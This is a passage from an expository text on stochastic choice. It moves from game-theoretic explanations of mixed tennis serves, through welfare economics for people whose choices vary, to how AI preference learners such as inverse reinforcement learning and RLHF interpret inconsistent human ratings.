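Even in equilibrium, the server has no obvious reason to mix. When the receiver leans left two thirds of the time, both serves win 65 percent of points, so she could serve left every time without losing anything until he noticed. In 1973 John Harsanyi proposed an explanation that economists call purification. He supposed that each player's payoffs vary slightly from one occasion to the next in ways the opponent cannot see. The server might feel a little more confident in her left serve on this point than on the last one. She then has a reason for every choice, but her choices look random to the receiver.

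Suppose her left serve is better or worse than usual by up to 1 percentage point, with every value in between equally likely, and only she knows by how much. Suppose the same is true of the receiver's chances when he leans left. She serves left when 0.30 − 0.45p plus her private advantage is above zero, where p is how often he leans left. He leans left when 0.45q − 0.24 plus his own private advantage is above zero, where q is how often she serves left. Solving the two conditions gives q = 54.1 percent and p = 66.5 percent, close to the original 53.3 and 66.7. As the private advantages shrink toward zero, the frequencies approach the equilibrium, although neither player ever randomizes.

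Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced quantal response equilibrium in 1995, which produces similar frequencies from errors. Each player chooses by the softmax rule and allows for the other's errors. In the tennis game, q and p then satisfy

q = 1/[1 + exp(−β(0.30 − 0.45p))] and p = 1/[1 + exp(−β(0.45q − 0.24))].

The table compares the two theories with the exact equilibrium. Its last column uses the improved left serve from the earlier example.

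| How the players choose | Serves left | Left serve's extra success | Serves left after improving that serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact equilibrium | 53% | 0 points | 44% |
| Private advantages of up to 1 point | 54% | 0.5 points | 44% |
| Softmax errors, β = 20 | 59% | 1.8 points | 52% |
| Softmax errors, β = 5 | 58% | 6.4 points | 59% |

When errors are large, the server uses her left serve slightly more after it improves, although she would use it less in the exact equilibrium. An experimenter could therefore estimate the size of the errors by changing one player's payoffs and watching what that player does.

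Large softmax errors also imply that the more common serve should win more often. In Walker and Wooders's data, one direction was more common in 37 of the 40 games, and it won more often in 18 of those 37, about what chance would produce. Those games are too short to rule out small errors. But if the men in Gauriot and colleagues' much larger data set had gained 1.8 points from serving in the same direction in every game, the test would almost certainly have detected it. Top male players therefore probably make small errors in judging the two serves, while O'Neill's participants seem to have made large ones.

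These comparisons measure how much payoffs or judgments vary, but they don't identify the source of the variation. Anderson and colleagues note that the random terms in their models could represent either slips or private information. The Gumbel terms in individual choice are ambiguous in the same way, because a passing taste and a misjudgment lead to the same choice frequencies.

Researchers need other evidence, such as the order of the serves, to tell private reasons from errors. A private advantage such as a favorable wind would probably last for several points, so a server responding to it would repeat the same serve. Real servers instead switch too often, which suggests that they are trying to look random or responding to muscle memory.

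An offer to let a die choose the direction of the serve would also help. A server with a private reason for her choice would refuse, because the die's result would not depend on what she knows. Someone who only wants to be unpredictable should accept, especially if she knows she tends to switch too often. The offer might also reveal a preference for randomizing, since Agranov, Healy and Nielsen found that many of the people who randomize in games also randomize when choosing between lotteries.

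Anderson and colleagues' fitted models suggest that poor choices can also come from mistaken beliefs. In the model that usually fitted best, a server tries to win each point but misjudges how well her serves work against her opponent. Given those beliefs, her choices are nearly the best she could make. Making them less noisy would not correct her mistakes, because she would repeat the same ones each time.

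## Judging what is good for a person whose choices vary

If a tennis player served left 53 percent of the time and her coach told her to serve left every time, she would lose points. Similarly, someone who books restaurants for a friend who picks A over B 70 percent of the time might always book A. Whether that helps the friend depends on why she sometimes picks B.

### Three ways to treat a 70/30 chooser

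If a person chooses between A and B by the softmax rule with β = 1, uB = 0 and uA = 0.847, she picks A with probability 0.7. We can let her choose each time, always give her A, or toss a weighted coin that gives her A with the same probability.

Suppose her tastes change, so that the Gumbel terms are real changes in her enjoyment. We can shift the terms to average zero without affecting her choices. If she always gets A, she averages 0.847. With the coin, which ignores her mood, she averages 0.7 × 0.847 = 0.593. When she chooses for herself, she gets the higher of the two scores. In the Geiger counter analogy, A and B together click at a rate of 2.33 + 1 = 3.33, so the higher score behaves like the score of a single option with utility ln 3.33, or 1.204. Her gain over always getting A comes from the days when she wants B. On those days she gets 1.204 from B on average, and would get only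 0.015 from A.

If the random terms are misjudgments, they affect what she picks but not how much she benefits from it. Choosing for herself gives her 0.7 × 0.847 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.593, no more than the coin does, and always getting A gives her 0.847.

If she likes variety for its own sake, her mixture is worth its average utility plus its entropy, 0.593 + 0.611 = 1.204. A coin toss with the same odds is worth as much to her if she does not mind who tosses the coin. Always getting A has no entropy and is worth 0.847.

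If the entropy term stands for effort instead, choosing with 70/30 precision subtracts 0.082 from her 0.593, leaving 0.511. Even the coin is better for her, since it gives the same odds without the effort.

| Why she sometimes picks B | She chooses | Always A | 70/30 coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her tastes change | 1.204 | 0.847 | 0.593 |
| She makes errors | 0.593 | 0.847 | 0.593 |
| She likes the mixture | 1.204 | 0.847 | 1.204 |
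| Being careful is tiring | 0.511 | 0.847 | 0.593 |

The same choices therefore support opposite policies. Always giving her A is best if she makes errors or finds choosing carefully tiring, but it leaves her worse off by 0.357 each time if her tastes change or she likes to mix. A better estimate of β would not show which policy is better, because changing β while keeping the 70/30 split multiplies every number in the table by the same factor.

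The top row assumes that each day's taste deserves full respect. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, doubt that it always does. They imagine a politician who is equally likely to speak as a Republican or as a socialist each time he addresses the same issues. A random preference model fits him perfectly, but most people would call him inconsistent. The objection seems weaker for restaurants, because people don't expect someone to want the same dinner every day.

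Giving her better information is a safer policy than any of the three. If she picks B because she misremembers the menu, showing her the menu could raise her average from 0.593 toward 0.847, and if her tastes change, seeing it does no harm. *Knowledge and Freedom* (2024) models someone who decides whether to intervene in another person's choice. The possibility of mistakes makes it less attractive to leave the other person free, and costless information can then raise welfare. But some people in the intervener's position would rather keep the chooser uninformed, because her mistakes suit them.

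### One rule for many people

Governments usually must set one policy for people with different tastes. Manski and Sheshinski (2023), in *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, study a planner who can either impose an option or let people choose, when people misjudge their own utility. If everyone has the same preference and the planner knows it, the planner should impose the best option, whatever kind of errors people make.

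Whether to impose an option is less obvious when people differ in which option is better for them. Suppose A is better for 70 percent of people and B for 30 percent, by one unit of utility either way. Imposing A gives people an average of 0.7 units more than their worse option would. Under free choice with softmax errors, each person chooses the better option with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β)), which is also the average gain in units. Free choice therefore does better if β is above 0.847, which is when people err less than 30 percent of the time.

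The planner needs to know both how many people have each taste and how often people with that taste choose wrongly. Manski and Sheshinski, in a paper updated in January 2026, think that planners rarely know this and that behavioral economists often claim to know more than they do. They cite a result Manski proved in 1997. Suppose treatment A works for 70 percent of patients and treatment B for 30 percent. If no patient responds to both, free choice cures everyone when all patients choose correctly and nobody when all choose wrongly. A planner who knows only the two success rates therefore knows nothing about how well free choice would work.

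### The log-sum

The 1.204 for changing tastes is an example of the log-sum, which economists use to value a menu:

(1/β) × ln[exp(β uA) + exp(β uB) + ...].

One way of judging what is good for a person whose choices vary goes back to Rosen and Small (1981), who adapted the usual tools of welfare economics to choices among separate options in *Applied Welfare Economics with Discrete Choice Models*. One of their main concerns was the excess burden of a tax, meaning the harm it does beyond the money it raises.

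Suppose utility is measured in dollars and the government puts a $1 tax on B. She then picks A 86 percent of the time, and the log-sum falls from 1.204 to 0.994. She loses 21 cents per choice on average, the government collects 14 cents, and the excess burden is 7 cents. But if her choices of B are errors, the tax does good by steering her toward A. The average value of what she gets, not counting the tax, rises from 59 to 73 cents.

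The log-sum is therefore right only if she has good reason to choose B when she does. It also rises whenever the menu grows, so it cannot show that an extra option tempts people into mistakes. McFadden (2017), in *Foundations of Welfare Economics and Product Market Applications*, later developed formulas for demand models in which people's tastes differ. He intends them partly for calculating compensation for buyers whom a seller misled about a product. In that case the source of the error is known and does not have to be guessed from the choices.

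### Ranking options where choices agree

The other methods need more than one pair of options. Suppose there are three restaurants, not all open every evening, and over a long period she divides her evenings among them as follows.

| Open restaurants | Goes to A | Goes to B | Goes to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 70% | 30% | |
| A and C | 80% | | 20% |
| B and C | | 55% | 45% |
| All three | 56% | 24% | 20% |

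If each menu comes up equally often, the best-fitting softmax utilities are 1.17 for A, 0.27 for B and 0 for C, and they reproduce every figure to within four percentage points. The log-sum value for her of having all three open is 1.71, and closing C would lower it by 0.20.

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a criterion that does not depend on why choices vary. Option x is better than y if the person never chooses y when x is available. For any two restaurants in the table, she sometimes chooses each one when the other is open, so neither ranks above the other. A fourth restaurant would rank below all three if she never chose it when any of them was open.

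The criterion never overrules a choice, since nothing on a menu can rank above an option that the person picks from it. Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other criterion with this property ranks more pairs, and that the ranking never goes in a circle if the data cover every menu. Suppose a person picks A over B, B over C and C over A, and picks A when all three are available. Then A ranks above B, and B ranks above C. A and C stay unranked because she has picked each when the other was available, so A is the only option that no other option ranks above.

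Because of this caution, the criterion can rank almost no options when choice is stochastic. A person who follows the softmax rule gives every option some probability, so the criterion ranks nothing for her. Bernheim and Rangel show that their criterion approaches the standard one as departures from consistency become small, but a departure is small in their sense when the odd choice is close to the best one, not when it is rare. A single visit to C in a thousand evenings leaves A and C unranked.

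The criterion can rank more options if the analyst includes moods in their descriptions, as Bernheim and Rangel allow. "A when she feels like A, and B when she feels like B" can then count as one option. If she always prefers this option to getting A every time, it ranks higher. When nobody else can see her mood, she can get this option only if she is allowed to choose.

The analyst can also leave out choices a person made while mistaken about the available options. Bernheim and Rangel mention American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road, although they know that traffic comes from the right. Stepping in front of a car this way doesn't show that they want to be hit. Bernheim and Rangel want evidence of faulty perception or attention, such as a test of what the person knew at the time, so that analysts don't discard choices just because they are inconvenient.

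### The ranking that needs the fewest swaps

Bernheim and Rangel ignore how often a person makes each choice. Apesteguia and Ballester, in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, use these frequencies to find a complete ranking. For each choice, they count how many available options a candidate ranking places above the one she picked, which is how many would have to swap places with her pick for the ranking to fit the choice. The best ranking has the smallest total across all her choices.

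Suppose each menu in the table comes up on 100 evenings. The ranking A, B, C needs 30 swaps for the first menu, 20 for the second, 45 for the third and 24 + 2 × 20 = 64 for the last, or 159 in all. The ranking A, C, B needs 173, and every other ranking needs more. The swaps index measures how inconsistent she is by the average number of swaps per evening under the ranking that needs the fewest, here 159 / 400 = 0.40.

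Apesteguia and Ballester prove that this method finds the true ranking if she picks the better of any two options more often than the worse, over all menus that contain both. This condition holds in several of the error models discussed earlier, including those with additive noise that has the same distribution for every option and those with a cost of precision.

The result can depend on how often each question comes up. In an example adapted from theirs, a person picks A over B 45 times, B over C 45 times, C over A 5 times, and B from all three 5 times. The ranking A, B, C needs the fewest swaps, 10. But she never picked A when C was available, so by Bernheim and Rangel's criterion C is better than A. If each of the four questions had come up 25 times and she had answered the same way, the ranking A, B, C would have needed 50 swaps and B, C, A only 25.

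Ok and Tserenjigmid object that the swaps index does not allow for indifference. Someone who is indifferent between A and B and picks each half the time ranks as the least rational chooser possible, although she loses nothing by it. The same problem affects people who like mixtures or whose tastes change, because the index counts every choice of B as worse for them than choosing A.

### Is a model of the chooser necessary?

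The restaurant table shows the choices of a woman who likes C best, then B, then A. A is next door and always comes to mind, but she thinks of B on only 30 percent of evenings and of C on 20 percent. She goes to her favorite of the open restaurants she thinks of, and if A is closed and nothing comes to mind, she thinks again. When all three are open, she goes to C 20 percent of the time, to B 0.8 × 0.3 = 24 percent of the time, and to A the other 56 percent. The softmax utilities and the swaps ranking both put the restaurants in the reverse of her true order. Apesteguia and Ballester acknowledge that their method can fail when people overlook options, and propose a modified index for such cases.

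Manzini and Mariotti argue in *Welfare economics and bounded rationality* (2014) that judgments about welfare should start from a model of how the person chooses. A researcher who suspected that a diner overlooks some restaurants could work out her true ranking from the table. When B opens, A's share falls from 80 to 56 percent, but C's stays at 20. If B were better than C, she would sometimes think of both and go to B, so C's share would fall too. C is therefore better than B, and B is better than A. Under the fitted softmax rule, opening B would cut C's share from 24 to 18 percent.

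However, changing tastes can produce the same table. Suppose another woman remembers every restaurant, and her ranking varies from evening to evening with these frequencies:

| Ranking that evening | Share of evenings |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 30.5% |
| A, C, B | 25.5% |
| B, A, C | 24% |
| C, A, B | 14% |
| C, B, A | 6% |

She goes to A rather than B on 30.5 + 25.5 + 14 = 70 percent of evenings, and the other figures match too. All her choices are right, and sending her to C every evening would make her worse off on most evenings.

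The main difficulty with the model-based approach is that many models can account for the same choices, and economists struggle to agree on the right one. Manski and Sheshinski quote a 2018 review by Douglas Bernheim and Dmitry Taubinsky that warns of this problem. The approach is nevertheless becoming more common. *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis* (Rees-Jones, 2024) describes researchers who model both what is good for people and what leads them to choose unwisely, such as incorrect beliefs.

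Giving each woman a list of the open restaurants every evening would show which one is forgetful. The forgetful woman would go to C whenever it was open, and the other would choose as before. Bernheim and Rangel could use the same kind of evidence without a model. If the forgetful woman reported which restaurants she had thought of, they could exclude the evenings when she overlooked an open one, and her remaining choices would rank C above B and B above A.

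### Is the majority choice a safe default?

Bernheim and Rangel see two problems with a rule of following what a person usually chooses. There may be several ways to count what is usual, and the person's rare choices may be the best ones. The forgetful woman illustrates the second problem, because she goes to C only when she remembers it. Asymmetric noise can also cause the worse option to be chosen more often.

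Even if A is better on average, always giving it to her is risky when she chooses it only slightly more often than B. Let p be the share of her choices that are A. Under the softmax rule with β = 1, always giving her A gains her (1 − p) × ln(p/(1 − p)) per choice if she picks B by mistake, but costs her −ln p per choice if her tastes change or she likes to mix.

| Her split | Gain if choices of B are errors | Loss if they are not | How probable errors must be to justify always giving A |
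|---|---|---|---|
| 52/48 | 0.04 | 0.65 | 94% |
| 70/30 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 58% |
| 90/10 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 32% |

For a 52/48 split, correcting her mistakes would gain almost nothing, because the options are nearly equal. For a 90/10 split, the majority choice is a reasonable default unless there are signs that she overlooks B. The percentages in the last column do not depend on β, but they do depend on the noise having a Gumbel distribution.

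Ok and Tserenjigmid avoid choosing between "most often" and "ever". For each menu they keep every option whose share is at least a fraction λ of the most popular option's share, and they look at the results for every λ. In the restaurant table, a λ above 0.83 gives the ranking A, B, C. Between 0.43 and 0.83, A is still best but B and C are no longer ranked against each other, since C gets 83 percent as many visits as B when only those two are open. Below 0.25 every restaurant is acceptable on every menu. They use the method to compare how consistent people are, but it also shows which parts of a ranking depend on small differences in share. It cannot correct for forgetfulness, because A is best or joint best at every λ.

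### When a revised choice deserves more weight

Bernheim and Rangel warn against automatically going by a person's second answer when she picks B, looks again and picks A. Suppose she chooses salad a week before a dinner and steak when the waiter comes. We could ask her which decision to follow, but that would repeat the problem, because her answer would be one more choice made at a particular time. If she answers a week ahead, she will probably favor the salad.

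A revision deserves more weight if she made it with better information or more attention. Suppose we start with no idea whether she prefers A or B, and she slips 30 percent of the time. She first picks B and then picks A. If she slips just as often on the second answer, the two cancel out and we are back where we started. If checking the numbers cuts her slips to 10 percent, the probability that she prefers A is

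(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 79 percent.

But if the experimenter's question is leading, so that half of those who prefer B also switch to A, the 0.1 becomes 0.5 and the probability that she prefers A falls to 44 percent. Her first answer is then a slightly better guide than her revised one. This possibility matters because Nielsen and Rehbeck's online participants revised their choices just as readily to fit the opposite of a rule as to fit the rule itself.

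The calculation also assumes that her preference did not change between the two answers.

### When she cannot rank the options

Someone who acts for a person with incomplete preferences can harm them by treating options they cannot rank as equally good. The woman with two utility functions could not rank lotteries A and B, even after a dollar was added to every payoff of A. Suppose she holds A with the added dollar. Her agent swaps it for B, since she does not prefer either, and later swaps B for the original A for the same reason, leaving her a dollar worse off than when she started.

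Bernheim and Rangel's results suggest a rule that prevents this. The agent should replace an option only if, whenever both are available, she never picks the old one unless she would also be willing to pick the new one. They prove that someone who follows such comparisons cannot become a "money pump", who loses money to others through a series of trades. But the rule favors the existing option, and Levitt's study of coin tosses suggests that this can be a serious drawback.

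If she doesn't hold either lottery yet, the agent can give her A, B or a coin toss between them, since none of these is worse than another under both of her utility functions. The 70/30 mixture also insures her against a choice based on the wrong function. This is a reason to offer her the mixture but not to impose it, because she may not share the agent's caution.

Letting her decide is easier to defend here than when she makes errors, since neither lottery is a mistake by her own standards. The main drawback is the discomfort of deciding. Many people accept a free coin flip when experimenters offer one, so it seems sensible to offer her one as well.

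## What AI preference learners assume about inconsistent answers

An AI preference learner often has only a file of choices, many from different people, whereas someone who acts for a friend can watch her, question her or let her decide. The learner's designers mostly use the softmax rule to turn these choices into a reward, the AI term for utility, and then train a system to collect as much reward as it can. Both steps involve an assumption about why people answer inconsistently.

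### From taxi routes to off switches

Inverse reinforcement learning is the inference of a person's reward from her behavior. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues did this in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008) for 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, using GPS records of about 13,000 trips. They set each route's reward to a weighted sum of its features, such as miles of highway and number of left turns. They assumed that a driver takes a route with probability proportional to exp(reward), with no separate β because the feature weights absorb it. Many other rules would have matched the drivers' average mileage and turns equally well. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest entropy because it adds no preferences beyond those needed for the match, and because they wanted to allow for noisy and imperfect driving.

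On trips held out of the fitting, the model's most likely route shared 79 percent of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72 percent for a route chosen by expected travel time. But the model's features described only the roads and turns, not traffic. Suppose a driver takes the highway on seven trips in ten and a back road on the other three, when the highway is jammed. The model treats her as someone who prefers the highway and sometimes departs from it for no reason, and a navigation system built on it would send her into the jam. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called a later version of the method the most popular form of inverse reinforcement learning at the time.

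Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extended the rule to almost anything a person does around a robot. They treat each act as a choice from a set of options, even if nobody listed the options. For example, a person who switches a robot off has chosen that over letting it carry on. The softmax rule then gives the probability of each option, using its average reward in place of its utility.

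Suppose a robot's software starts with even odds that carrying on is 2 units better or 2 units worse than stopping, and assumes β is 1. The owner lets the robot carry on seven times and switches it off three times. Each decision shifts the odds by a factor of e², or about 7.4, toward the option she chose, so the final odds are about 3,000 to 1 that carrying on is better. That conclusion is dangerous if she switched the robot off each time because a child had come into the room.

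Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by imagining a person who accepts falling short of the best reward by some average amount. If she picks A 70 percent of the time and its reward is 0.85 higher than B's, her average shortfall is 0.3 × 0.85, or about 0.25. The formula assumes that she loses reward each time she picks B. It also cannot represent a preference for mixtures, because, like expected utility theory, it values a chance device at its average reward.

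### Following a 70/30 split through training

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the softmax rule to comparisons. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and usually took 3 to 5 seconds to pick the one they preferred. One neural network, the reward model, learned to score the clips so that the softmax rule predicted these answers. A second network controlled the robot or played the game, and learned to maximize the predicted reward. Developers now train chatbots in much the same way, using pairs of replies instead of clips, and call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

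Suppose raters prefer A to B 70 percent of the time. If the reward model gives A a probability of P, training minimizes the average penalty

−0.7 × ln P − 0.3 × ln(1 − P),

which is lowest at P = 0.7. The model therefore learns a reward gap of 0.85. Raters seldom see the same pair twice, so in practice the split comes from many similar pairs.

Christiano and colleagues modified this formula by assuming that 10 percent of answers are random, because people sometimes slip even when one clip is far better. The probability of choosing A is then 0.05 plus 0.9 times the softmax probability. To produce a 70/30 split, the softmax probability has to be 72 percent, and the gap grows to 0.96. This assumption works like the tremble that Loomes and his coauthors added to random preferences. Under it, 5 of B's 30 points come from slips and the other 25 from the softmax rule.

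The second network then maximizes the learned reward. If it produces A with probability p and B otherwise, its average reward is 0.85 × p higher than if it always produced B. The best p is therefore 1, so the trained network never produces B, even though raters chose it three times in ten. A 51/49 split in favor of A would lead to the same result, because any positive gap in reward is enough.

Training can stop short of this point. Developers often add an entropy bonus, which rewards unpredictability so that a system keeps trying new things while it learns. With a bonus of weight w, the best probability of A is 1/[1 + exp(−0.85/w)]. This is more than 99.9 percent at w = 0.1 and 70 percent at w = 1, where the system maximizes the same sum as a person who likes mixing. Chatbot developers usually also penalize a model for drifting from its starting behavior, which preserves some variety. But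 developers choose the weight to make training work, so the variety that remains has no particular connection with the variety in people's answers.

### What a learner could do instead

If the rater chose B by mistake, or because being careful was too tiring, the AI should always produce A. The other explanations call for different behavior.

| Why she answers 70/30 | What would serve her | What the learner needs to know |
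|---|---|---|
| She makes errors | A every time | That she would take back her choices of B |
| Her tastes change | A or B, depending on the occasion | What distinguishes the occasions |
| She likes the mixture | A 70% of the time | That she accepts the mixture when offered it |
| She cannot rank A and B | A question, or both options | That a small improvement doesn't settle the choice |
| She is exploring | B until she has learned enough | What she has already tried |

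Suppose a woman wants short replies from a chatbot on weekdays and long ones at weekends, so she prefers the short reply 71 percent of the time. A reward model that doesn't see the date gives short replies a reward 0.92 higher than long ones, and the chatbot sends her short replies at weekends too. If the model's input includes the date, her answers are consistent. This works only for causes that show up in the data. If her preference depends on her mood, and the data don't reflect it, the chatbot has to ask her.

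Designers could preserve a mixture by setting the entropy weight so that the system reproduces the split in a person's choices. A recipe assistant that suggested fish three nights in ten would suit someone who likes variety, but it would repeat the mistakes of someone who had picked fish by pressing the wrong button.

If designers can't tell which explanation applies, the earlier calculation favors letting her decide each time unless her choices of B are more than 58 percent likely to be errors. That calculation doesn't include the nuisance of being asked, which may well outweigh the gain when the choice is as minor as the length of a reply.

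### Many raters, one reward

Pooling answers from different raters makes disagreement between them another possible cause of inconsistency. The reward model learns the same gap of 0.85 between A and B whether every rater picks A 70 percent of the time or 70 percent of raters always pick A and the rest always pick B.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as anything that affects the answers but is missing from the model's input, such as the rater's identity, the day of the week, her instructions or a random error in her judgment. In the paper's main example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families that have no use for information about grants for low-income students.

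Suppose 80 percent of users prefer other content by 1 unit of utility, and the remaining 20 percent prefer the grant information by 10. On average the grant information is better, by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units. But if everyone answers without error, 80 percent of comparisons favor the other content, and the softmax fit puts the grant information 1.39 below it. A comparison records which option a person prefers but not by how much. Softmax learners infer the strength of a preference from how inconsistently people answer, which doesn't work here because each user always gives the same answer.

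Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, the learned reward ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate against the others. The result can go against the majority. Suppose 70 percent of raters rank four draft replies A, B, C, D and the other 30 percent rank them B, C, D, A. A beats each of the others 70 percent of the time. B beats A only 30 percent of the time but always beats C and D, so it wins 77 percent of its comparisons and gets the highest reward. If the raters had compared only A and B, A would have received the higher reward. The same would happen with a single rater whose ranking changed from day to day in the same proportions.

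Raters can also exploit the rule. If the 70 percent pretended to like B least, B would win only 30 percent of its comparisons, and A would get the highest reward. Since these raters would give the same false answers every time, repeating the questions would not expose them.

To address this, Siththaranjan and colleagues estimate a range of possible scores for each reply instead of a single number. They tested this on a dataset from Anthropic, an AI company, in which some raters had looked for helpful and honest replies and others for replies that did not go along with harmful requests. The model had no information on which aim applied to each rater's answer, but it gave a wide range of scores where the two aims conflicted. Penalizing replies with a wide range made the model much less likely to prefer replies that complied with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to break its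 safety rules.

A wide range is a good warning, but it doesn't identify the cause. Siththaranjan and colleagues treat random error as one more kind of hidden context, and when the error follows a bell curve, their setup becomes Thurstone's model. Designers still have to find out whether raters disagree with each other, waver or make mistakes, and the obvious way is to ask the same person the same question again.

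### How often raters contradict themselves

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people the same moral questions more than once. Researchers use questions of this kind to teach AI systems moral judgments. Participants decided which of two patients should receive a kidney, given facts such as how many years of life each would gain and how long each had waited. In the larger of two studies, six pairs of patients appeared twice per session, among dozens of other pairs, for up to ten sessions over two weeks.

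The 52 participants departed from their own usual choice at most 1 percent of the time on three pairs where nearly everyone agreed, and 12 to 14 percent of the time on three controversial pairs. Only five people were consistent on all six. On the most evenly divided pair, answers from two different people would differ about half the time, and two answers from the same person would differ about a fifth of the time. Most of the split therefore came from disagreement between people, but a learner that attributed all of it to disagreement would be wrong, because some of it came from people answering inconsistently.

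Misclicks explain little of the inconsistency. After each choice, participants saw a confirmation window, and they went back in less than 2 percent of cases. They were also less consistent when a softmax model fitted to their answers gave the two patients similar values. This could reflect error, but also weak preferences that shift from day to day.

Boerstler and colleagues then fitted a separate model to each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80 percent of all possible patient pairs. Even models fitted to artificial participants who followed fixed rules without error agreed on only 89 percent, because 60 questions are too few to identify a rule exactly. About half of the disagreement between sessions may therefore be due to small samples. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) adds that a person's first few choices in an unfamiliar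 setting can be unstable, which is a particular problem for a learner that picks each question based on earlier answers.

Raters of chatbot replies seem to waver at least as much. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a person, had ten people judge pairs of replies again after three days. They preferred the same reply in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. Some of the other answers changed only to "about the same", so fewer than 32 percent were reversals. People preferred the same reply 74 percent of the time when they had first called it "much better" and 59 percent when they had called it "slightly better". Softmax predicts a difference in this direction, but with so few answers this one could be due to chance. The researchers nevertheless tested their models only on the "much better" answers. That removes noise, but also the close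 cases, where changing tastes and a wish for variety would show up most.

Developers increasingly use language models as raters, and these models also give inconsistent answers. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that two older models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, changed about 14 percent of their verdicts when they compared the same replies again, with most of the changes on a minority of the questions. The cause is known, because a language model picks its words at random, with probabilities from a softmax formula. Turning off the randomness would make the verdicts consistent but not necessarily sound, because GPT-4o-mini also tended to favor whichever reply came first.

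#### Sorting the inconsistent answers

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that designers should sort inconsistent ratings by cause before training on them. They distinguish four kinds of answer. A rater may have no opinion and answer only because the task requires it, in which case designers should drop or discount the answer. She may form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, in which case designers should write better questions. She may misunderstand the task, in which case designers should fix it. Or she may have a real preference, which is worth training on.

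They accept that a softmax-style reading can suit preferences formed on the spot, since a person who picks A in 75 percent of contexts plausibly has a weak preference for it. They object that the same reading assigns a weak preference to someone who has no preference, and to someone whose answers depend on the wording of the question.

Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in one dataset in which a rater had scored the same exchange twice, with scores at least 15 points apart out of 100. One rater gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They classed 25 of the 44 cases as having no opinion behind them and 14 as preferences formed on the spot. Because they had selected cases with large differences, these figures don't show how common such ratings are. They also relied on the content of the exchange to classify the cases, reasoning that nobody has a real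 opinion about a greeting.

They report that when people rated how harmful requests were, the less consistent raters gave scores 13 points lower on average. Leaving these raters out reversed the majority verdict on 19 percent of requests. They conclude that inconsistency is biased toward leniency and so does not average out. Part of this link may come from the scale, though. A strict rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict herself, so a filter for consistency would favor strict raters even if they were no more careful.

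Their tests are also based on the assumption that real preferences are stable. A person whose tastes change, or who likes variety, would fail the tests, and designers would discard her answers as noise.

### Ties and refusals

Christiano and colleagues let raters say that two clips were equally good or that they couldn't compare them. In training, the researchers counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and left out every pair that a rater couldn't compare.

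Suppose 100 raters compare clips A and B, and 49 choose A, 13 choose B, 28 call it a tie and 10 refuse to answer. Splitting the ties gives 63 votes to 27 and a reward gap of 0.85, while dropping them gives a gap of 1.33. You can't tell from either gap that more than a third of the raters didn't pick a side, and in both cases the trained system produces A every time. This doesn't harm raters who are indifferent. But for those who couldn't compare the clips, the reward model fills in a ranking from other pairs, because it gives every clip a number and ranks any two clips whose numbers differ.

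Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, consider it a basic flaw of reward functions that they cannot leave two options unranked. For example, a person may be unable to rank living in a democratic country where she risks poverty against living in a rich one without political freedom. One remedy they suggest is to give each option a range of values. If A is worth 3 to 5 and B is worth 4 to 6, the learner leaves them unranked, even after a small improvement raises A's range to 3.1 to 5.1. An option worth 7 to 8 ranks above both. A system with such a model can recognize a hard choice and let her decide.

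How often this would matter is unclear. In Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment, people said they couldn't rank two gambles in only about 3 percent of comparisons, though choices between countries are surely harder. A learner with wide ranges would also ask so often that it would be of little use. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves stress that a representation of preferences has to be compact and give guidance in new situations. They would still use reward learning, but only for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off their values.

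### Why more behavior is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the difficulty would remain even if a learner could predict a person's behavior perfectly. They split an explanation of behavior into a reward and a planner, the process that turns the reward into actions, and prove that any reward fits any behavior if the planner is chosen to match. For the person who picks A 70 percent of the time, all of these explanations fit exactly:

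- A is better by 0.85, and she follows the softmax rule with β = 1.
- B is better by 0.85, and she follows the softmax rule with β = −1, so she tends to pick what she likes less.
- A and B are equally good, and she picks A 70 percent of the time whatever they are worth.

Scientists usually choose among competing explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation, and find that this does not help. The second explanation, with the perverse person, needs only two minus signs added to the program for the ordinary person. The third is little more than a description of her behavior, which every other explanation must also reproduce, so the others can't be much shorter. A realistic account that includes her values, forgetfulness and biases would be longer, so a preference for simplicity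 counts against it. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could always design one in which a favorite explanation is short.

They conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people value or how they err that can't be learned from observation alone. Some are easy to accept, such as that β isn't negative. But when someone chooses A 70% of the time and B 30%, the learner also has to assume that choosing B was an error, a temporary change in preference or deliberate randomization, and reasonable people disagree about which. Response times, revised answers and responses to the offer of a coin flip are also behavior, so they help only when combined with a further assumption, such as that people answer faster when they prefer one option more strongly.

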